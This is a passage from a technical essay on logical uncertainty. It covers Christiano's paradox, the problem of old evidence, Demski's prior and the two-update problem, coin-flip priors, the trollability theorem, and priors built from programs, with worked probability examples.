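Gietelink Oldenziel suspects that Christiano's paradox is the same as an older problem in the philosophy of science. The standard example is Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, which moves slowly around the sun in a way Newton's theory couldn't fully explain. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *the problem of old evidence*, which quotes a book by Sprenger and Hartmann, astronomers tried adding assumptions such as another planet inside Mercury's orbit, but observations didn't support them. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained the anomaly, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory.

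Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesian reasoning can't explain how old evidence confirms a new theory. Garber, who named the problem, quotes his argument in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. By 1915 astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century, so it had probability 1, and conditioning on it would have left the probability of general relativity unchanged. Glymour called it absurd that old evidence couldn't confirm a new theory. He pointed out that Copernicus had relied on centuries of earlier observations, and that Newton had argued for universal gravitation from laws Kepler had established.

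Garber separates two questions. The first is why we still call Mercury's orbit good evidence for general relativity when it no longer changes anyone's mind. He thinks a counterfactual can explain this, because learning about the orbit would have raised our confidence if we hadn't already known about it. The second is how Einstein's confidence could actually have gone up in 1915, which a counterfactual can't explain.

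Garber answers that Einstein learned something new in 1915, namely that his theory implied the old observation. Standard Bayesian theory rules out such a discovery because it requires agents to be certain about all logical relations, and Garber finds this requirement absurd. He thinks not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress has.

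Garber considers two models of learning logical facts. In the evolving probability model, an agent who discovers that a hypothesis h implies the evidence e sets P(e given h) to 1 and then adjusts its other probabilities until they are coherent again. Garber objects that the model doesn't settle whether the agent should raise P(h), lower it or leave it alone. He also dislikes having one rule for logic and another for observations. The most serious problem is that the model gives no result in the Mercury case. If P(e) is already 1, P(e given h) is too, and the agent has nothing to adjust.

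Garber therefore prefers conditioning, and treats "h implies e" as a sentence like any other. To do this, he gives up the picture of a Bayesian agent as a robot scientist that handles every sentence of science at once. He compares the theory to a pocket calculator, where the user enters only the sentences that matter for the problem. "h implies e" is entered without internal structure, so coherence doesn't force its probability to be 0 or 1. Garber adds one rule to make it mean an implication: if h and "h implies e" both hold, then e must hold. In his numerical example, e is already certain and the other probabilities are as follows.

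| | h implies e | h doesn't imply e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At first h has a probability of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Learning that h implies e removes the right-hand column, and the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Garber proves that probabilities of this kind exist under mild conditions, but his rules don't require an agent to have them. If we change the entries to 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, h still starts at 0.4, and the same discovery lowers it to 0.25. He acknowledges that finding out whether scientists' opinions had the right structure would require studying the historical cases, and he has only an intuition that they did. Glymour accepted that discovering the connection is what matters, but he thought the interesting question was what kind of connection makes evidence relevant to a theory, and that degrees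 of belief help little in answering it.

Philosophers still disagree about Garber's solution. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with finding flaws in Garber's arguments. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no such approach can work and that ordinary Bayesian theory already has a simple solution. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that newer versions, which require only that the theory make the evidence likely, are unsound or poorly motivated. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) denies that there was ever a problem and attributes the apparent one to a misunderstanding of Bayesian analysis. It claims that a proper analysis gives Mercury's orbit considerable weight. But the odds formula gives the orbit weight only if its probability is below 1 given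 that general relativity is false. Anyone who defends the ordinary theory this way still has to decide which state of ignorance to calculate from.

### How far the two problems coincide

Both problems arise because a fact with probability 1 can't support anything. Both also assume logical omniscience, at least in the extreme case, where the prior gives every theorem of PA probability 1. But the agents learn different things. In 1915 the discovery was the logical link, since the observation was already known. In Christiano's scenario the strong agent discovers φ(3) itself. The link is trivial, since anyone who understands "for all x, φ(x)" knows that it implies φ(3), so "H implies φ(3)" has probability 1 from the start and conditioning on it would change nothing.

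Garber's solution to the Mercury case therefore doesn't carry over directly, but his method does. If the agent can be unsure about φ(0), and gives it the test case's probability of 0.55, then it can condition on φ(0) when it finds the proof, which doubles the odds of H. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) applies the same idea to mathematics. The reasoner stays certain of sentences that are true by virtue of "and", "or" and "not" alone, but may be unsure about other logical implications. The paper presents this as a partial proposal, since philosophers have no agreed solution to the problem of logical omniscience.

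Garber's complaint about evolving probabilities also closely fits the strong agent. The agent has set the probability of each of twenty instances to 1, restored coherence and left H at 0.1, and the evolving-probability model has no rule against this.

Demski thinks that even someone who accepted this defence of the strong agent in Christiano's paradox should find it unconvincing for the older problem of old evidence. Few people want to conclude that physicists were wrong to be impressed by Mercury's orbit.

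In one respect, though, the strong agent has an easier task than Einstein did. When astronomers first measured the anomaly, general relativity didn't exist, so nobody could have raised its probability then. The strong agent was already considering H when it deduced φ(0). It therefore only needs a rule for changing its probability for H when the proof comes in, and doesn't have to work out what it would have believed if it hadn't known the instance.

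## The view that learning a proof should work like seeing evidence

Demski and Garrabrant noticed that the priors they were studying didn't use conditioning, the obvious candidate for such a rule. One can add a sentence to the axioms before building one of these priors, or build the prior without it and condition on it afterwards. Garrabrant's *The Two-Update Problem* states the problem as the fact that P_T(φ) need not equal P_∅(φ given T), where P_T is the prior built on a list of axioms T and P_∅ is the prior built on no axioms. Demski first noticed this mismatch in his own prior from 2012, and he and Garrabrant then found it in every other proposal they came up with.

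### Building a theory from random sentences

Demski defines the probability of a sentence as the chance that the following process will keep it:

1. Draw a sentence at random. A simple grammar builds it symbol by symbol, with a fixed chance for each choice, which is why the prior favours short sentences.
2. If the new sentence contradicts the axioms or the sentences kept so far, discard it. Otherwise keep it.
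3. Return to step 1 and continue for ever.

The process never ends, but it settles any particular sentence φ after finitely many draws. When φ comes up, the process keeps it unless the list already refutes it, in which case the process keeps "not φ" when that comes up. Each run therefore produces a completion, so the prior is coherent.

A program can only approximate step 2. After each draw, Demski's program spends a limited time t looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, it removes the last sentence it added and keeps drawing. The run stops when φ or "not φ" is on the list. The program then records which one and starts again with a larger t. The share of runs ending in φ converges to P(φ).

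### A pool of five sentences

In a small version of this prior, the two ways of learning a sentence give different results. The pool consists of A, not A, B, not B and "A implies B", each equally likely at every draw, and the run starts without axioms. The table shows how a run can end after each possible first draw.

| First draw | A, B | A, not B | not A, B | not A, not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
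| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| not A | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| not B | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| A implies B | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| average | 37/120 | 16/120 | 30/120 | 37/120 |

For example, after "A", the next draw that matters is "B", "not B", or "A implies B". Two of these three lead to "B", so its probability is 2/3. After "A implies B", each of the other four sentences has a 1/4 chance of coming next. Drawing "A" forces "B", and drawing "not B" forces "not A". If "not A" or "B" is drawn instead, a fair coin flip decides the other claim. The probability of "A, B" is therefore 1/4 from drawing "A" plus 1/8 from drawing "B" and then getting "A", or 3/8 in total. The other entries follow in the same way.

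Conditioning on "A implies B" removes the column "A, not B" and leaves 104 of the 120 runs. B holds in 37 + 30 = 67 of them, so its probability is 67/104, or 0.644. If "A implies B" is instead an axiom, every run starts with it on the list, and only the row for "A implies B" matters. B then has probability 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8, or 0.625.

The difference comes from the 16 runs in 120 that end in A and not B. Conditioning removes these runs, whereas with the axiom the same draws end differently. In 8 of them, A came first, so the process now discards not B and later keeps B. In the other 8, not B came first, so the process discards A and ends with not A. The number of runs ending with B therefore rises from 67 to 75, which is 5/8 of the 120 runs.

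Garrabrant uses this recycling of runs to prove that Demski's prior is monotonic, which means that adding consequences of φ to the axioms never lowers the probability of φ. A run that had rejected one of those consequences could not have kept φ, so recycling that run cannot lower the probability of φ. Garrabrant had also worked on the "Worst Case Bayes" prior, which picks the probabilities whose score is best in the least favourable case. That prior is not monotonic. He describes a weighting of sentences under which the probability of "A and B" starts at about 1/4 and falls to nearly 0 once "A or B" becomes an axiom, although "A and B" implies "A or B". He abandoned the prior because of this failure.

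### What the program does with a new proof

A second form of the problem concerns the approximation. Suppose "A implies B" is a theorem, but the program working with the five-sentence pool hasn't yet found the proof. It gives B a probability of 67/120, or 0.56. Once its searches are long enough to find the proof, it removes "not B" from any run that already contains A and continues the run. This has the same effect as adding an axiom, so B moves to 0.625. A program that conditioned on the theorem would have discarded the whole run and moved B to 0.644. Demski thinks the two forms are the same problem.

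This explains how Christiano's two agents come to differ. When the machine reports that φ(3) holds, an agent conditions on the report, which eliminates every run that had kept "not φ(3)". None of those runs contained the universal statement H, so H gets a larger share of the remaining runs. When an agent proves φ(3) itself, it only removes "not φ(3)" from those runs. The runs still count, and H only gets another chance to be added to them.

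*Naturalistic Logical Updates* identifies the paradox with this difference between an agent's own theorem-prover and an external one. If you know that another computer uses the same logic as you, its proofs should affect you in the same way as your own. The strong agent violates this principle without making any mistake in its deductions.

### The easy patch

One could try to remove the problem by defining P_T(φ) as P_∅(φ given T) for any finite, consistent list of axioms T. In the example, this replaces 5/8 with 67/104.

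Demski thinks this patch misses the point, because even without axioms the program still has to find which sentences contradict each other. With the same five sentences, the program may not yet have found that A, not B and "A implies B" can't all be true. It then keeps "A implies B" in every run and treats A and B as two fair coin flips, so B has a probability of 1/2. When it finds the contradiction, conditioning would remove the quarter of runs with A and not B, raising B's probability to 2/3. Demski's program instead removes only whichever of the three sentences came last, which raises B's probability to 67/120, with or without the patch.

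Infinite lists of axioms cause a further problem, because if all the axioms together have probability 0, conditioning on them means dividing by 0. PA has infinitely many axioms, since it needs a separate induction axiom for every property its language can express. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the key advance of the later "modified Demski prior" was that it can give certain infinite lists a positive probability. But in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 3*, Demski reports that this version still treats an axiom differently from evidence.

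In *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, Garrabrant shows that conditioning on one axiom after another can keep lowering the odds of a sentence that the axioms never decide, which is a problem for defining the result for an infinite list as a limit. Suppose the axioms so far leave a sentence s undecided, and a second sentence r is still undecided even if s is true. Either "s and r" or "s and not r" has at most half the probability of s. If it is "s and r", adding the axiom "s implies r" rules out "s and not r" but nothing in which s is false, so the odds of s fall by at least half. After ten such steps, each with a new r, the odds are at most 1/1,024 of what they were.

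Each new axiom follows from "not s". If adding a sentence's consequences as axioms can't lower that sentence's probability, the infinite list must leave s with probability 0. Yet the list doesn't refute s, because a refutation would use only finitely many axioms, and each finite part of the list is consistent with s. Demski's prior built directly on the infinite list would give s a positive probability, because s could be the first sentence drawn. So the patch can't reproduce the axiom version here, and it makes the agent certain of "not s", which it can't prove.

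In the comments, János Kramár disputes that a good prior must be able to condition on such lists. His reason is that probably no program can print them. The objection is reasonable for PA, because a program can easily print PA's axioms. Benya Fallenstein replies that in a suitable language the only obstacle to printing Garrabrant's list is that no program can compute the prior's own probabilities. She finds this worrying, because we want to reason about computations that need more resources than our own estimates do.

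### Starting without logic

The more ambitious response is to update only by conditioning. The agent starts with a logically ignorant prior, which gives some probability to logically inconsistent combinations of sentences, and conditions on every proof. For example, conditioning on a proof that φ implies ψ removes all combinations in which φ is true and ψ is false. The update is the same whether the agent found the proof itself or got it from a machine.

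Philosophers have defended a similar view of how people learn. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) builds on an idea Ian Hacking published in 1967. A world is personally possible for you if you haven't ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other means. Someone who has never seen a proof that there are infinitely many primes may not have ruled out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes. Learning that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup removes some of your personally possible worlds, and so does completing a truth table. Pettigrew concludes that empirical and logical learning have the same kind of effect by different methods.

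This also weakens a standard argument for logical omniscience. The Dutch book argument shows that if your probabilities break the usual rules, someone can offer you bets that you consider fair but that together lose you money in every possible world. If "every possible world" means every logically possible one, you have to be certain of all theorems to be safe from such bets. Pettigrew thinks the relevant worlds are the personally possible ones, so a set of bets that loses in all logically possible worlds doesn't show that you're irrational if you haven't done the reasoning that would reveal the loss.

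None of this proves that an agent must learn from proofs by conditioning. Demski allows that perhaps neither of the two updates should be Bayesian, and he is suspicious of the alternatives mainly because of Christiano's paradox. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* adds an argument from self-modification. An agent that responds to proofs in some other way would do better, judged by its earlier beliefs, if it rewrote itself to condition on them. The post says that this argument isn't yet well worked out and that the whole approach depends on it.

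A logically ignorant prior would have to meet four requirements to do the job:

- **Convergence.** As proofs accumulate, the probability of each sentence should settle down, and the final values should form a coherent prior.
- **Independence from the order of proofs.** Conditioning on the same finite set of proofs gives the same result in any order. But a reasoner never has all the proofs, and its search determines which ones it has so far. The limit shouldn't depend on the search. Nor should anyone be able to drive an undecided sentence up and down at will by choosing which true proofs to show. A reasoner that is trollable in this sense could also mislead itself by looking for proofs in an unlucky order.
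- **Approximability.** A program must be able to approach the final probabilities.
- **Confirmation.** Proofs of instances should raise the probability of a universal statement, as observations of them do. Hutter and colleagues put the confirmation of universal statements on their own wish-list for priors.

Confirmation cannot reach certainty for some laws, because no coherent, approximable prior gives probability 1 to every true universal statement with checkable instances.

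### The test case under Demski's prior

To run the test case, take a pool of twenty equally likely sentences: H, nine of its instances, and the negations of all ten. Assume that the process knows that H implies each instance, and that H also covers further cases, so that it can be false even if all nine instances hold. Let p(m) be the probability of H when m instances are still open. The next draw that matters is one of 2m + 2 sentences. H makes H true, while "not H" and the m negated instances make it false. Each of the m instances leaves H undecided with m − 1 instances open. Therefore

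p(m) = (1 + m · p(m − 1)) / (2m + 2), with p(0) = 1/2.

This gives p(9) = 0.0999, almost exactly the 0.1 in the test case. Taking k instances as axioms, which is also how the program incorporates proofs, changes the probability to p(9 − k).

For conditioning, we also need the chance that the k instances hold and H is false. Each of the k instances must come up before its negation, which has a chance of 2^−k, and H must then fail in a pool with 9 − k open instances. The combined chance is 2^−k · (1 − p(9 − k)), so

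P(H given k instances) = p(9) / (p(9) + 2^−k · (1 − p(9 − k))).

| Instances learned | H after conditioning on them | H after absorbing proofs of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

A strong agent that has proved all nine instances assigns H a probability of 0.50. A weak agent that has proved none of them overtakes it after four answers from the machine, which take 15 seconds, and reaches 0.99 in about eight and a half minutes. The strong agent does better here than in the original test case, where its proofs didn't change its probability for H at all, but the paradox remains.

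Demski acknowledges that when his prior covers the full language instead of twenty sentences, conditioning on more and more instances of a universal statement doesn't bring its probability to 1. For a property φ that the axioms say nothing about, the process might start by drawing the sentence "φ(0) holds, φ(x + 1) holds whenever φ(x) does, and φ fails for some x". This is consistent without an induction axiom for φ. It implies φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but also that φ fails for some x. Because this sentence has a positive chance of being drawn first, the probability that φ fails somewhere can't shrink to zero, however many true instances are seen.

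## The simplest ignorant prior: a coin flip for every sentence

The easiest logically ignorant prior to write down treats the truth of each sentence as an independent fair coin flip. The sentences φ, "not φ" and "φ or ψ" all get separate flips, so at the start there is a 1/4 chance that φ and "not φ" are both true. The agent then searches for proofs and conditions on what it finds.

Because the coins are independent, this agent learns nothing about the other sentences from a proof of a single sentence. Only proofs that connect sentences matter, since they rule out combinations of truth values.

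### Halving and doubling the odds

Call a sentence fresh if no earlier proof has involved it. Suppose ψ is fresh and φ starts with probability 1/2. The table shows what happens if the agent proves either that φ implies ψ or that ψ implies φ.

| φ | ψ | Before | If φ implies ψ | If ψ implies φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
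| false | false | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A proof that φ implies ψ halves the odds of φ, lowering its probability from 1/2 to 1/3. A false φ implies ψ automatically, while a true φ implies ψ only if ψ is also true, which has probability 1/2. By the same reasoning, a proof that ψ implies φ doubles the odds of φ, raising its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. The odds change by the same factor whatever the starting probability of φ.

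For any sentence χ, φ implies "φ or χ", and "φ and χ" implies φ, so the agent can always find new implications involving φ. Suppose it starts with φ at 1/2 and finds ten proofs that φ implies "φ or χ", with a new χ each time. The odds of φ fall to 1 to 1,024, which is a probability of 1/1,025. Twenty proofs that "φ and χ" implies φ, again with a new χ each time, then multiply the odds by 2^20, or about a million, and the probability of φ rises to 0.999. All thirty proofs are correct, but similar proofs exist for every sentence, so they shouldn't change the probability of φ.

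The probability of φ can settle strictly between 0 and 1 only if new proofs change its odds by factors that approach 1. But a proof that links φ to a fresh sentence changes the odds by a factor of 2, however many proofs came before. As long as such proofs keep coming, the probability of an undecided φ can settle only at 0 or 1, if it settles at all, and which one depends on the order of the proofs. The prior therefore fails the requirements that probabilities converge and that they not depend on the order of proofs.

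### Learning the whole truth table

This may seem an unfair test of the prior, because the agent has learned only part of what "or" means. Here is how the probability of φ changes as the agent learns the rest, starting from the eight equally likely combinations of φ, χ and "φ or χ".

| Facts learned so far | Combinations left with φ true | Combinations left with φ false | Odds of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
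| none | 4 | 4 | 1 to 1 |
| φ implies "φ or χ" | 2 | 4 | 1 to 2 |
| χ also implies "φ or χ" | 2 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| if φ and χ are both false, so is "φ or χ" | 2 | 2 | 1 to 1 |

Once the truth table is complete, each combination of truth values for φ and χ allows exactly one value for "φ or χ", so the compound sentence no longer makes any combination more likely than another. A prover that always completed one truth table before starting the next would undo every change it made to the probabilities.

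The probability of φ still wouldn't converge. Each new χ moves the odds of φ through 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 before they return to 1 to 1, and there are infinitely many sentences to use as χ. A prover that starts ten truth tables before completing any of them lowers the probability of φ to 1/1,025 along the way.

One could build the truth tables in from the start by flipping coins only for sentences that don't have "and", "or" or "not" as their outermost connective, and calculating the truth values of the rest. This helps with "φ or χ" but not with quantifiers. If H is "for all x, φ(x)", then H implies "for all x, φ(x) or χ(x)". That sentence begins with "for all", so it has its own coin, and proving the implication halves the odds of H. But "for all x, φ(x) and χ(x)" implies H, and proving that doubles the odds of H.

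### The test case under the coin-flip prior

To run the test case, we give H a coin with probability 0.1 and leave the instances at 1/2. The agent starts without any logic, so it has to learn that H implies φ(0). Learning this halves the odds of H from 1:9 to 1:18, and then learning φ(0) returns them to 1:9. If the agent learns φ(0) first, the odds of H stay at 1:9 because the two coins are independent. Learning the implication afterwards doesn't change them either, because it only rules out cases where φ(0) is false, which the agent has already ruled out.

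| Stage | Odds of H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 to 9 | 0.1 |
| after proofs that H implies each of φ(0) to φ(9) | 1 to 9,216 | 0.0001 |
| after learning φ(0) to φ(9) | 1 to 9 | 0.1 |

In the original test case, ten instances raised the probability of H from 0.1 to 0.991. The agent knew from the beginning that H implied its instances, and the 0.1 already took this into account. To match that here, we could choose a starting probability that proofs of the ten implications would lower to 0.1. That probability is 0.991, so the ten instances would only return H to where it started. H also has infinitely many instances, so proving enough implications would bring any starting probability below 1 as close to 0 as we like.

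The strong agent no longer falls behind the weak one, because both condition on everything they learn and neither gains any confidence in H. After 17 minutes with the machine, the weak agent still gives H a probability of 0.1, and so does the strong agent, which has deduced twenty instances of H. A false instance would still refute H, so agents with this prior can reject general laws but can't confirm them.

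### The trollability theorem

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* had already noted that a logically ignorant prior needs more structure than assigning 1/2 to every sentence if it is to give reasonable results. In 2016, Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that no amount of structure can ensure that each new proof changes the probability of φ less than the one before, if the prior is computable and the agent learns only by conditioning on theorems.

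The simplest version of his theorem, whose proof he credits mainly to Garrabrant, makes three assumptions about the prior P:

- P is computable, which means that a program can calculate P(φ) for every sentence φ. This is stronger than being approximable.
- P is propositionally coherent. It obeys the rules of coherence for everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone.
- P is weakly non-dogmatic, which means that no theorem of PA has probability 0. Otherwise the agent couldn't condition on that theorem.

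Now take any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. An adversary, whom Demski calls a troll, can bring x as close to 0 or to 1 as he likes just by choosing which theorems of PA to prove to the agent. To lower x, he proceeds as follows:

1. He finds a theorem t for which P(t given x) is at most 1/2.
2. He proves "x implies t" to the agent. This is a theorem because t is one. If x is false, it holds automatically, and if x is true, the agent gives it a probability of at most 1/2. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half.
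3. He goes back to step 1 with the agent's new probabilities, which still meet the three assumptions.

To raise the probability of x, the adversary lowers that of "not x" in the same way. He never has to lie, but he does have to show the agent "x implies t" without showing it t. If he then proved t, the odds of x would recover at least partly, as they did in the test case when the agent learned φ(0).

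The post gives a real example of the effect. The axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. People who hear about this may trust the axiom less, which isn't obviously irrational. But an adversary can always find more such consequences, for true sentences as well as false ones.

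### Why the adversary always finds a suitable theorem

Suppose the adversary got stuck, so that P(t given x) was above 1/2 for every theorem t. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given x. A program could then calculate P(s given x) for any sentence s and output "yes" if it is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The program would always halt, and it would return "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence.

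No such program exists. If there were one, we could write a second program, D, that runs it on the sentence "D prints 0". (A program can refer to its own code by a standard trick.) D prints 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if the answer is "no". PA can prove which number D prints. If D prints 0, then "D prints 0" is a theorem, so the answer must have been "yes", but then D would have printed 1. If D prints 1, then "D prints 0" is refutable, so the answer must have been "no", and D would have printed 0.

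A program can tell provable sentences from refutable ones by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time, and one reader in the comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* thinks the task is trivial. But as another reader replies, the program in this argument also has to halt on sentences that have neither, and the search would go on forever.

The argument also works if the program can calculate P only to within a small margin of error. We then replace 1/2 with 2/3, so the odds of x fall by at least a third at each step instead of at least half.

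### Conditioning on provability

In Demski's main version of the theorem, from *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, the agent conditions on "t is provable" instead of t, so that it makes no difference who found the proof. The agent's prior resembles Demski's from 2012, except that it checks each randomly drawn sentence for consistency only in GLS, a logic for reasoning about which sentences are provable. GLS includes the principle that whatever is provable is true. A program can always determine what follows in GLS, so this prior is computable. The post presented the prior as a solution to Christiano's paradox but left open whether its probabilities converge.

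The theorem covers every computable, weakly non-dogmatic prior that is coherent with respect to GLS. An adversary can lower P(x) as far as he likes if the agent is unsure whether PA refutes x, and can raise it as far as he likes if the agent is unsure whether PA proves x. To lower P(x), he picks a theorem t such that, given that PA doesn't refute x, the agent gives a probability of at most 1/2 to PA not refuting t. He then shows the agent that "x implies t" is provable. The agent now knows that if PA doesn't refute x, it doesn't refute t either, because a refutation of t would give one of x. So each time he does this, the odds that PA doesn't refute x fall by at least half. Since the agent believes that only false sentences are refutable, P(x) can't be higher than the probability that PA doesn't refute x.

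This version protects a sentence once the agent is certain that PA can neither prove nor refute it. But Demski proves that the agent must stay unsure about some undecidable sentences forever. An adversary can take any sequence of proofs and insert extra ones that repeatedly lower and raise the probabilities of these sentences, so the probabilities never converge, even if the prover eventually finds every theorem.

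### An adversary the agent can predict

The adversary has to search for theorems that the agent finds improbable given x, which might take a lot of computing power. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, a follow-up from May 2016, sketches a proof that he doesn't need to search. He can go through all the theorems of PA, t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and prove that an undecidable x implies each of them.

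In the version where the agent conditions on the theorems themselves, the reason is short. If x is false, all these implications hold automatically. After n of them, the odds of x have therefore changed by a factor of exactly

P(t₁ and t₂ and ... and tₙ given x).

If this factor stayed above some positive number forever, a program could use P to generate a random completion containing x, one sentence at a time, with a positive chance of including every theorem of PA. Given some finite beginning of the completion, that chance would exceed 2/3. Every theorem would then have a probability above 2/3 given that beginning, and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/3, so a program could tell them apart after all. The factor must therefore tend to 0, and so must the probability of x.

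The follow-up shows that the agent can't predict the next theorem well enough to limit the total change in x, even if the adversary lists the theorems in a simple order and the agent has far more computing power than the adversary. Good enough predictions would limit the change because the agent would give each theorem a probability near 1 in advance, so the proof would hardly move x. Avoiding this result would require giving up computability or coherence, or weakening the agent's predictions so much that it never becomes nearly certain of a regular pattern.

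An agent can make the adversary harmless by proving each t before he gets to it, because "x implies t" then contains nothing new. The agent must not choose its proofs by guessing what he will show next, since he would then still influence what it learns. This doesn't help if the agent's own prover follows an unlucky order.

Even an order that looks fair can lead to extreme probabilities. Suppose an agent with the coin-flip prior takes ten sentences it has proved nothing about, then proves that each implies the next. Only eleven equally likely combinations of truth values remain, because once one sentence is true, all the later ones must be. The last sentence is true in ten of them and the first in only one, so their probabilities become about 0.91 and 0.09. This difference comes only from their positions in the chain.

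### What the theorem leaves open

The probability of a sentence that PA can prove or refute will reach 1 or 0 once the agent finds the proof or refutation. Until then, the adversary can manipulate this probability too, so the agent can be almost certain of a sentence that it later refutes. Demski gives this answer to the possible objection that the probabilities of undecidable sentences don't matter much.

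The theorem also doesn't exclude convergence for well-chosen orders of proofs. A reader of *All Mathematicians are Trollable* asks whether the probability of x would at least stay within some range if the prover followed each proof of "x implies y" with a proof of "not x implies y". The two implications together are equivalent to y, so proving both multiplies the odds of x by the ratio of P(y given x) to P(y given not x). This ratio is 1 only if the agent considers x and y independent. Without some limit on these ratios, the pairs could still move the probability of x a long way in one direction.

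At a MIRI discussion, someone suggested that the agent goes wrong by ignoring where its information comes from. If someone shows you only red balls from a ball pit, your conclusion about the pit should depend on whether they picked the balls at random. The theorem applies to agents that condition on t, or on the provability of t, but not necessarily to agents that also condition on how they came to see t. Demski couldn't find a good way to model this, but *An Untrollable Mathematician* reports that Sam Eisenstat later avoided the theorem's conclusion by conditioning on each sentence's position in the sequence of proofs.

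Another response is to stop requiring the agent to condition on proofs. Demski had argued that an agent that responds to proofs in any other way would want to rewrite itself. He at first saw the theorem as a conflict between this argument and the wish for an agent that nobody can manipulate. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, published in June 2016, he concluded that he had overestimated the importance of conditioning. An agent has no reason to rewrite itself if it trusts its future beliefs, meaning that if it learned it would later give φ probability p, it would give φ probability p now. This trust forces its future beliefs to match its current conditional probabilities only if it knows exactly how it will respond to each proof. With hard mathematics it usually doesn't know, because it may later do calculations that it can't yet predict.

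### No correct hypothesis

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace the oscillations to a general weakness of Bayesian learning. Many of its guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the prior gives some probability to the true hypothesis. If this assumption fails, an agent may still predict almost as well as its best hypothesis, but the probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses can oscillate forever.

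For example, suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The coin is actually fair. Each heads multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tails divides them by 1.5. If the agent starts at even odds, it gives the 60% hypothesis a probability of 0.98 after ten more heads than tails, and 0.02 after ten more tails than heads. A fair coin tossed forever is certain to produce both surpluses, and larger ones, so the agent will keep swinging between near certainty in one wrong hypothesis and near certainty in the other. If it had also given the fair coin any positive probability at the start, that probability would have approached 1.

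In mathematics, a computable prior can't include the right hypothesis, because no program can compute a prior that respects all the consequences of PA. If an agent starts with a prior that violates logic somewhere and corrects it with each new proof, its beliefs "wildly oscillate rather than approaching reasonable estimates", as Demski and Garrabrant put it, because none of the prior's hypotheses is correct.

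Demski and Garrabrant compare probability to a scale on which possible worlds are the weights, and logic to a tree that keeps growing from its axioms. Placing a weight requires knowing what the hypothesis predicts, and the tree may not have grown that far. The coin-flip prior roughly amounts to putting weights on both sides until a proof removes one, but then the scale never comes to rest. They therefore doubt that conditioning on proofs captures how mathematicians form conjectures, except within a restricted subject that has a sensible prior designed for it.

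## Ignorant priors built from programs

No hypothesis in the coin-flip prior agrees with every proof, so new proofs keep disrupting its probabilities. Before the trollability theorem, Demski, Garrabrant and Fallenstein looked for a logically ignorant prior with at least one hypothesis that does, and they built their candidates from computer programs. These priors are harder to compute than the coin-flip prior, but that may be useful because the theorem covers only computable priors. It might not apply to a prior that can only be approximated.

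### Reading a program's output as truth values

The obvious starting point is the Solomonoff distribution, which comes from feeding coin flips to a universal machine. If all the sentences of arithmetic are numbered, the nth bit of the output can represent the truth value of the nth sentence (1 for true, 0 for false). Every finite string of bits has a positive probability, so an agent can condition on any finite number of proofs.

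The problem arises in the limit, when the agent has found every proof in PA. Only the completions of PA are then left, and the machine prints a completion with probability zero. A program without coin flips can't print one. It's less obvious that adding coin flips doesn't help, because a machine that just copies its coin flips almost always prints a sequence that no program could print without them.

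But the previous section's argument about randomly generated completions applies here too. If the machine printed a completion with positive probability, that probability would be above 2/3 after some finite run of initial flips. A program could then simulate the ways those flips might continue until more than a third of them agreed on a sentence, and so tell theorems from refutable sentences. No program can do that, so the machine must print a completion with probability zero.

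*Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) credits the first proof of this result to Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare, and also proves a stronger one. The chance that the first n truth values can be extended to a completion falls to zero as n grows, and a program can calculate a bound on how fast it falls.

Conditioning on all of PA would therefore mean dividing by zero. The adversary from the previous section can also keep the probabilities from converging as the proofs come in. If he proves that an undecided sentence x implies every theorem and the negation of every refutable sentence, the strings in which x is true are ruled out unless they make every theorem true and every refutable sentence false. A string does this with probability zero, so the probability of x falls to 0.

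Conditioning on the laws of logic alone, without PA's axioms, doesn't help. The limit is then defined, because a program can print every truth about a world in which 0 is the only number, and those truths are consistent. But PA is false in that world and in every other world that still has positive probability.

### Adding a halting oracle

Fallenstein suggested giving the programs a halting oracle, the device from section 2 that determines whether any given program halts. With the oracle, a program can print a completion of PA, because it can check whether the sentences already listed refute the next one. If this program is ℓ bits long, the coin flips produce it with probability 2^−ℓ. Completions now have a positive probability, so conditioning on PA is well defined.

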